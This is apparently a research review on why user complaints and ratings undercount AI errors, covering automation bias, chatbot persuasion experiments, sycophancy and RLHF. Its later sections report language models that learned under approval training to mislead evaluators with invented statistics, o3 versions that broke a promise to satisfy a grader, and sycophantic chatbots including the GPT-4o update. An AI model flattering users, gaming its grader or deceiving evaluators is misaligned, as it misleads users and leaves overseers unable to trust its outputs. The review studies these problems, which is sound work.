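If the targets were AI errors, the system in the bottom row would be far better than the one in the top row, and users would be right to prefer it. The count of noticed errors would also show roughly the right trend, falling by 98.5% when the true number fell by 98%. But the share of errors missing from the count would rise, because people miss one in 14 in the top row and three in ten in the bottom row.

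Part of the effect may come from the laboratory set-up. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back a hasty key press. Wolfe and colleagues later found that it persisted in harder searches of simulated luggage, where people missed rare weapons because they had become less willing to call anything a weapon. Users can usually go back to a chatbot's answer, so the first finding is relevant, but only if something prompts them to look again.

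Unlike the searchers, AI users can also choose not to check. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals an error, and that an undetected error wastes 100 minutes of the user's time. Checking then saves time only if more than 2% of answers are wrong. At an error rate of 3%, a sensible user checks everything and finds 30 errors per 1,000 answers. If the rate falls to 1.5%, the same user stops checking. Noticed errors fall from 30 to almost none, and unnoticed errors rise from none to 15.

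This user has made a good decision, because the expected loss is now 1.5 minutes per answer, less than the two minutes that checking used to take. The decision is much worse if a doctor or lawyer saves the time but a patient or client bears the loss. In either case, errors almost disappear from the complaint log, although they have only halved.

The rise stops once people no longer check, because a further fall in the error rate can then only reduce the number of unnoticed errors per task. The total can still grow if people give the AI more tasks. An AI that makes a tenth as many errors per task but does twenty times as many tasks makes twice as many errors, and reviewers who have learned to expect none will miss more of them. Reviewers may also miss more errors because they are out of practice. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who found precancerous growths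 in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was a before-and-after comparison over a few months, so changes in the patients could explain some of the fall.

Each of the clinical experiments above used a single error rate, so none directly tests whether doctors catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves. The closest evidence suggests they don't. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them (2.3%). By the trial's strict definition, pathologists harmed a diagnosis by adopting the AI's error in 12 of those 120 readings, a low share for such a rare error. This may understate how often they missed the AI's errors, because the definition presumably excludes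 cases where the pathologist would have made the same mistake unaided.

### Algorithm aversion and the users who catch errors

Other research finds that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on human ones. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study trusted the model too much in some cases and too little in others. When they were wrong and the model was right, they failed to adopt its answer 36% of the time, almost exactly as often as they gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

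Research on automation bias is compatible with research on algorithm aversion, because aversion follows errors that people have seen. In Dietvorst's experiments, participants learned the true outcome after each forecast. A radiologist who misses a cancer that the tool failed to mark gets no such feedback, at least not that day, so has no reason to trust the tool less. Algorithm aversion therefore damages a system's reputation only for the failures people notice. A company that responds to lost customers will have the same incentive to fix those failures as one that responds to complaints.

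Whether the adviser is a machine also doesn't seem to matter much. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The review of medical education cited above reports that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A pathologist can check advice against the slide, but checking a written diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making one. The doctors in Chanda's study also had to commit to an answer before they saw the model's. This may have helped them defend their own answer, but the study had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

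The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect on errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Similarly, students in Skitka's first experiment who felt that the computer had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

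Another common proposal is to show people the basis for a machine's advice. In slides on NASA's engineering academy site, the presenters argue that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, and that transparency can reduce those problems. But the medical results are less encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An explanation helps only if it looks different when the advice is wrong, and the citations in Chanda's study often looked the same either way.

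Case-specific warnings seem to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 doctors trained in using AI, who again saw six cases with errors planted in three. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method depends on the other models recognising the error, which they may do more often when a researcher has planted it than when it is a mistake that all of the models tend to make.

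Hospitals could monitor detection by recording how often doctors overrule the AI. Sánchez proposes studying this rate but warns against using it alone. A rate near zero could mean that doctors accept everything, that the AI is accurate, that the cases are easy or that the workflow leaves no room to disagree. A high rate could mean that doctors are alert, or that they are tired of alarms and dismiss them all. The rate also excludes omission errors, because when the AI flags nothing, there is no recommendation to overrule.

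## Why people accept confident and persuasive wrong answers

A reader can recognise a wrong answer from prior knowledge, an outside check or a visible sign in the answer itself. The tenant with the false thirty-day deadline did not know the statute and did not look it up, so only the wording of the reply could have revealed the mistake. Many chatbot users are in the same position, because people tend to ask about things they don't know, and checking takes up some of the time the chatbot saves. Whether they notice a mistake therefore depends largely on whether wrong answers look different from right ones.

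### Signs of error in the text

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, studied the language model that Apple lets app developers use on its devices. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model had stated a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, of which 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong. They measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence. They then trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using only those features.

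Pandey and colleagues scored the classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the classifier picks out the wrong answer when given one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.548 (95% confidence interval 0.525 to 0.571), which means it picked correctly in about 55 pairs out of 100. A more flexible classifier reached 0.566. Pandey and colleagues describe these results as equivalent to chance because both scores were reliably below 0.60, the lowest they considered useful. The first classifier's interval excludes 0.5, though, so it did detect a faint signal.

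The model's stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. It averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions and tended to be very slightly higher when the answer was wrong.

This test examined features and involved no human readers. People who know a little about the subject can notice an implausible claim, which none of the 15 features captures. The classifier learned from thousands of graded examples, so it might still do better than someone who knows nothing about the subject. The result may not apply to the long replies of a leading chatbot, because the model was small, with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its short answers left little room for clues.

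Other small models differed in how visible their errors were. The same method gave an AUROC of 0.542 for Google's Gemma, 0.591 for Meta's Llama and 0.641 for Ministral. Pandey and colleagues state that the Apple model's errors were harder to spot than any other model's, but their figure for Gemma is slightly lower than for the Apple model. If users can pick up on the same features, they will notice a larger share of Ministral's errors than of Gemma's, and complaints will make Ministral look worse relative to Gemma than it is.

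People can miss a plain error even when they are looking for one. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 working professionals to judge whether 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning problems were correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had planted an error in the final yes-or-no conclusion and left the reasoning above it intact, so a careful reader could find the error without an outside source. The table gives the researchers' estimates by answer length.

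| Length of answer | Wrong answers judged wrong (95% interval) | Right answers judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% |

Participants rejected correct short answers about as often as incorrect ones, so their objections did not indicate whether an answer was faulty. The apparent advantage of medium length is much less certain. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three groups afterwards without controlling the length. Only seven answers across the three groups were wrong, so one or two easy problems could have produced the peak at medium length. The low detection overall is harder to dismiss, because finding errors was the participants' whole task.

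People may be more likely to accept wrong answers when the material is dense. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers as credible.

### Experiments with assistants that are always wrong

A user who can't judge a single answer might still learn over time that a chatbot is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball has a smoother surface than a scale model of the Earth. The researchers chose hard questions, and students got about half of them right, no better than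 guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, in conversations of up to five minutes, and answered again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a chatbot running GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted it as persuasive if the participant switched.

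The groups differed mainly in whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The next table shows how often the chatbot won the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
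| 3: participant sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the most informative because it randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so both chatbots argued for a wrong answer in that conversation. The chatbot with the good record had been right in the four earlier conversations. Without feedback, the chatbot with the bad record talked 48% of students out of a correct answer and the one with the good record 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%, so students had learned to tell the two apart.

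But feedback showing that a chatbot has been accurate can also make its next error harder to catch. Students who had seen the chatbot get four answers right were more likely to accept its fifth, wrong answer than students who had received no feedback (67% compared with 38%).

Students without feedback rejected many of the chatbot's false claims but did not become warier of it. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. If that is right, noticing one error does little to help a user notice the next, unless something confirms that it was an error.

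Prior knowledge gave some protection. In conversations pooled from all four experiments, true claims had an estimated advantage over false ones of about 1 percentage point when participants were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points when they were 90% confident. But confidence is an imperfect guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Self-rated expertise in a subject did not predict resistance, but enjoyment of effortful thought modestly predicted it.

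The arguments themselves also mattered. In the third experiment, a conversation changed 42% of final answers, compared with 17% for students who saw only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, GPT-5 won 83% of its conversations and human advisers won 65%. This gap appeared in first conversations, before either had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people trust chatbots highly from the start, and that bad experiences reduce that trust more than good ones increase it.

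Flattery may be part of the explanation. When a chatbot's first message flattered the participant, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation.

Arguing back sometimes exposed a false claim. GPT-4.5 occasionally gave up its assigned position, almost always when that position was false, and it then won only 8% of the disagreements. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, it gave up in 54% of the conversations where it had to defend the wrong answer, presumably because the arithmetic is hard to dispute. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then dropped the two questions on which GPT-4.5 gave up most often, but it had still given up in 4.6% of its false arguments on the remaining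 questions. A model that follows instructions better, or that training has made more convincing, may give users fewer clues that a claim is false.

These percentages don't estimate how often people accept errors in daily use. An ordinary chatbot makes most of its mistakes without being told to deceive, and it doesn't contradict the user every time. Participants earned nothing for being right, and most were undergraduates. The comparison between people with and without feedback is more reliable, because these conditions applied equally to both groups. The finding that students without feedback learned nothing about reliability is less certain than the finding that feedback helps. It rests on 97 students in the third experiment, few enough that a modest effect could have been missed, although the second experiment found the same.

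### Doubting, checking and relying

Someone may doubt an answer but not check it, or check it and miss the error. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, therefore separate scepticism, verification and reliance. They find that nearly all studies measure reliance, but few measure scepticism or verification. The distinction matters for complaint counts because a user who doubts an answer but follows it anyway will usually have nothing definite to report.

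In the first Jones experiment, participants who had seen the chatbot fail four times rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them followed it in the fifth conversation. They were unsure of their own answers to that question, so switching was not always unreasonable. But a survey of their attitudes would have given a misleading picture of their behaviour.

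Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people do while they work. They gave 77 participants three tasks and a GPT-4 chatbot with planted misinformation:

- ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, using a chatbot with a deliberately wrong ranking;
- summarising a 700-word article about sneezing, with 11 altered facts in the chatbot's version;
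- planning a trip to Copenhagen, with 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

The chatbot defended its errors if anyone questioned them. Participants could have caught many of these errors, since the article was on the screen during the second task and they could use a search engine for the third. In the ranking task, people did worse with the chatbot than without it.

Software logged every click, scroll and paste, and the researchers looked for sequences of actions associated with keeping more of the planted errors. In the travel task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot pasted whole paragraphs five or six times a minute without editing them. People who relied on it less pasted one to three times and often revised the text. They also tended to read the task closely before using the chatbot, which gave them something to compare its answers with.

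Nine participants in the ranking task had doubts, paused, and then typed a follow-up question, such as why salt tablets would be useful. This pattern appeared only in groups with high overreliance. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me." The follow-up question probably felt like a check to these users, but it only exposed them to more arguments from the same source. The groups were small and the researchers found the patterns by searching the data, so the link between follow-up questions and overreliance needs confirmation. It fits the result that conversation persuades more than a bare assertion.

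People describe themselves as more cautious. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Asked in an open-ended question whether they check its results, 75% of the 890 who gave a usable answer said they did so at least sometimes. Only 13% said "always." A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources.

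The 75% is a share of people, not a detection rate, which would be a share of errors. A person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully claim to check sometimes. The figure also doesn't show whether the checks succeeded. Some people described reading the result for tone or grammar, which would not expose a false deadline. People may also overstate how much they check, because checking sounds responsible.

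People also choose which answers to check. In the survey, 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may skip answers whose only errors are hard to spot. For errors that a user would not recognise unaided, the detection rate for errors of kind $k$ is roughly

$$d_k = v_k \, s_k,$$

where $v_k$ is the share of those errors that users check and $s_k$ is the share of those checks that succeed. Suppose users check half of the errors that look odd and 5% of those that look normal, and that four checks in five succeed. They then detect 40% of the odd-looking errors and 4% of the normal-looking ones. If a campaign persuaded them to check every odd-looking answer, the first rate would double to 80% and the second would stay at 4%. People would be safer, but their complaints would be even less representative of the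 errors that remain.

Some respondents said they had checked the tool's answers at first and stopped once they trusted it. That is sensible if the early checks were thorough. If they were not, users may have come to trust the tool because they missed its errors.

### What raises detection, and what it costs

Quick feedback has the clearest experimental support, but it is hard to provide because someone has to establish the right answer. Researchers already know the answer in laboratory experiments. Outside the laboratory, as Jones and colleagues point out, it may take months to learn whether financial or career advice was right, many other causes can affect the outcome, and some personal or political questions never get a settled answer. The tenant gets feedback on the twentieth day, when it is too late to use. Feedback also raises trust in assistants that have earned it, which has the effect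 on later errors described above.

Warnings are easy to add but do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Participants in the Jones experiments had also read that the adviser might not always be correct. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives no reason to doubt one more than another. Kelley and colleagues also found that respondents preferred instructions to double-check over reminders that AI gets things wrong.

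Expressions of uncertainty can be more useful when they vary with the actual risk of error. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people judged answers more accurately when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence. This requires a confidence signal that tracks accuracy, and the Apple model's stated confidence did not. Poorly targeted expressions of doubt may also lead people to reject good answers along with bad ones. In an experiment with 400 participants that the review cites, a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words both reduced overreliance in some conditions, but neither generally made people better at choosing when to rely on the advice.

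Explanations and source links both make an answer look more complete, but they affect reliance differently. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues, which the review reports, explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while source links reduced reliance on wrong ones. A link makes checking easier, but the user still has to open it and judge whether it supports the claim. The dermatology study suggested that a citation that only seems to support a wrong answer may make people more likely to accept that answer.

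Repeated sampling needs no effort from the user. Software puts the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in how it generates each reply, and withholds the answer if the replies disagree. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well and to vary what it makes up. When Pandey and colleagues tried this with five samples on trivia questions, the degree of agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.749, while none of the signals they took from a single reply exceeded 0.555. On 76 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist, confident invented answers fell from 75% to under 3%.

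In a test of 103 ordinary factual questions, the model originally gave about 44 right answers and 59 wrong ones. With the consistency check, it answered only 29 questions, 24 correctly and 5 incorrectly. The check removed 54 wrong answers, but it also removed about 20 right ones and left nearly three quarters of the questions unanswered. With a looser threshold, the model would answer more questions but make more errors. Taking five samples also requires about five times the computation, which drains the battery when the model runs on a phone.

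Checking whether a model's answers to the same question agree does not catch errors that the model repeats. A model that has learned a common misconception or an outdated statute may give the same wrong answer five times out of five. In the test, about one in six of the answers that passed the check was still wrong, and a user who knew about the check would have more reason to believe those answers. A company could use disagreement between samples to find suspect answers that nobody has complained about, but if it counted only those, it would miss its model's most consistent mistakes.

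## Sycophancy and training on user approval

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. People often like it, so it can make the company's records look better, whereas an error that a user overlooks usually leaves them unchanged. Suppose a tenant writes an angry letter to the landlord and asks a chatbot whether it is fair. The chatbot replies that the letter is firm and fully justified. The tenant clicks the thumbs-up button and sends the letter, and the landlord, who had been willing to negotiate, stops answering.

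Users who overlook an error normally rate the answer no higher than they would a correct one, but they can rate a flattering reply higher than an honest one. A company that chooses between two models by their ratings will therefore tend to choose the more flattering one, and if it also trains on those ratings, its next model will probably flatter more.

A single flattering reply is hard to identify. If a chatbot tells a tenant that their letter was justified, that might be honest advice, and no statute settles whether the letter was fair. Excessive agreement shows up only when someone compares, over many cases, how often a chatbot takes the user's side with how often other people do.

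### Experiments with sycophantic advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for 11 language models, followed by two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly, keeping only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average. The human figure is zero because of how the posts were selected, so some of the 51% may be ordinary disagreement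 with Reddit. However, Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds up against other baselines, such as the judgments of paid online workers. On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

The experiments tested how such endorsement affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum, without knowing how the community had ruled, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the other, participants recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to approve or disapprove. The approving chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do. The table gives the estimated effect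 of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

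People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were more willing to consult it again. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received approving replies.

Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, they described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not significantly reduce its influence on them.

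The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The disapproving chatbot treated the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the results combine the effects of flattery and scolding, and part of the preference for the flattering chatbot may be a dislike of being scolded. In the live chats, the researchers had asked for ambiguous disputes and nobody had established who was right, so some participants who became more confident may have had good reason. The evidence that sycophancy misleads people is therefore stronger for the imagined disputes, where participants' judgments could at least be compared with a community verdict. The evidence that people prefer sycophancy is similar in all three experiments.

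### How users rate conversations that mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to check 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could lead the user to false beliefs, to moral judgments that were not really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Outright fabrication was rare, and the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, as when the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

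To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, for all three kinds.

When the transcript showed signs that harm had already happened, the share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average if the user had adopted a false belief, but well below average if the user had acted against their own values or judgment. Some users in the second group had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me." Users who had adopted a conspiracy theory mostly kept believing it, even after ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators.

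This contrast is partly circular, because the classifier used regret as one sign of a harmful action, and people who regret something will tend to rate it badly. But it does show that the thumbs ratings reflect what users knew, since they fell where users knew that something had gone wrong and rose where users did not. The ratings can't show that the distortion was the reason people liked these conversations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply.

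### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Misleading ratings would matter less if companies used them only to monitor their models. Many companies also train on human approval, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works in four steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good replies.
2. People read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one.
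3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score $r$, and in the usual formula the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%.
4. The original model writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

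In this loop, only the people in step 2 can check whether a reply is true. If they miss a certain kind of error, the reward model learns to score replies containing it as if they were correct. A model can then earn better scores by making fewer errors or by making errors that people don't notice, and the training does not distinguish between the two.

A simplified calculation shows when each of these happens. Suppose raters approve 90% of right answers, 80% of convincing wrong answers and 30% of plainly wrong ones, and each round of training makes each type of answer more or less common in proportion to its approval rate. Real training is more gradual and usually penalises large departures from the original model, but it shifts the mix of answers in the same direction. The table shows the effect of three rounds in a subject where the model can usually answer correctly and in one where it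 rarely can.

| | Familiar subject, before | Familiar subject, after | Unfamiliar subject, before | Unfamiliar subject, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 88% | 10% | 30% |
| Plainly wrong answers | 30% | 2% | 60% | 7% |
| Convincing wrong answers | 10% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| **Answers that raters approve** | **71%** | **88%** | **51%** | **80%** |

Approval rises steeply in both subjects. In the familiar subject, the model has mostly replaced plain errors with right answers. In the unfamiliar one, right answers have tripled, but convincing errors have more than doubled and now outnumber everything else. The share of answers that are wrong but approved has risen from 42% to 53%.

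With many more rounds of training, right answers would outnumber convincing errors in both subjects, because raters approve them slightly more often. More training doesn't correct sycophancy in this way. If raters approve 90% of flattering replies and only 80% of candid ones, the ratio of flattering to candid replies grows by an eighth each round. A model that begins by flattering users in 10% of its replies would flatter them in 54% after twenty rounds, and more training would raise that figure further.

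Real raters are not so consistent, and how far RLHF increases sycophancy in practice is an empirical question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after RLHF, possibly because raters favoured agreeable replies. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because a rater's choice between two replies cannot show whether the chosen one was better or only more agreeable.

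A test by Sharma and colleagues suggests that raters' preferences need not lead to ever more sycophancy. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then selected the replies that scored highest with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set changed the share of disempowering replies little. The reward model did not show the bias found in the raw thumbs ratings, but it did not correct the behaviour either. The language model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a modest effect.

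### Testing whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported the first direct test of this selection effect on human evaluators. Earlier researchers had told models to deceive people or designed rewards to encourage deception. Wen and colleagues used a standard training method to test whether models would become more misleading without deliberate encouragement.

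The researchers trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. For the story questions, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and a general one, trained on votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, to imitate their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

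The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each story question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program. They could consult the story or run the code, earned more for correct judgments, and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers approved | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
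|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. Wen and colleagues calculated the acceptance rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the number of errors is the same in both columns. On the story questions with the task-specific reward, evaluators caught 59.0% of those errors before RLHF and 34.9% afterwards. A count of noticed errors would have fallen by 41%, even though the model had not improved on those questions. After training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers in that setup, right and wrong, which is worse than chance.

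The evaluators were no less careful after RLHF. They used their full three minutes on the stories in both conditions, and after RLHF they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of simulated approval. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the change seems to come from what the training rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

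The models' errors looked different after RLHF. Before it, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators easily spotted. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. The programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

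### A critique of the experiment

The study's obvious limitations are its small models and the short time its evaluators had. A much larger model might find the right answer more often and so have less to gain from persuasion, or it might be better at persuading. The time limits are easier to defend, because many people who rate chatbots also do so quickly.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports a more serious problem in the code. During training, the software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to a few hundred. The paper estimates that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the story. The model usually couldn't find the right answer,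 and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so persuasion was almost the only way to score well. This is an extreme version of the unfamiliar subject in the calculation above.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed these faults and repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model that could read longer texts, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original setup. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the full stories accounted for most of the gain.

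The original researchers replied that they limited the information by design, since real evaluators often cannot check long documents. This is a fair point about the reward model but a less convincing one about the model being trained, because few developers would deliberately train a model on questions about text it cannot see, and because the original paper did not mention shortening the text.

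The critique leaves the central question open. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the remaining 28% of wrong answers had become harder to spot. They also retrained only one of the three setups. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a milder fault that may or may not explain the result. The original figures are therefore best read as evidence of what approval training can do when a model has little chance of being right, not as an estimate of what well-run training does. But companies do train models on tasks that the models can't yet do and raters can't easily check, and the original setup may resemble those cases more closely than the corrected one does.

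### Models that learn what the grader wants

The model in Wen's experiment could have become more persuasive without representing its evaluators, because persuasive arguments scored well. More recent evidence suggests that some models learn to act on what they believe a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

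A model that does what its developers want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

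The copies of a late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when they had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 9% of the time when they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On 14 coding tests with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also sided with the grader more on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

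The experiment used research versions of a model, and an automated program, not a person, graded their code, so it does not show that chatbots in public use calculate what will please their users. It does weaken the case for a common remedy, finding bad behaviour and training against it. Højmark and colleagues argue that if a model has learned to follow its grader, such training may only update its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model would then behave well where it expects a grader to notice, and a fall in noticed failures would be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

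### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval misleading a company is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it released over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

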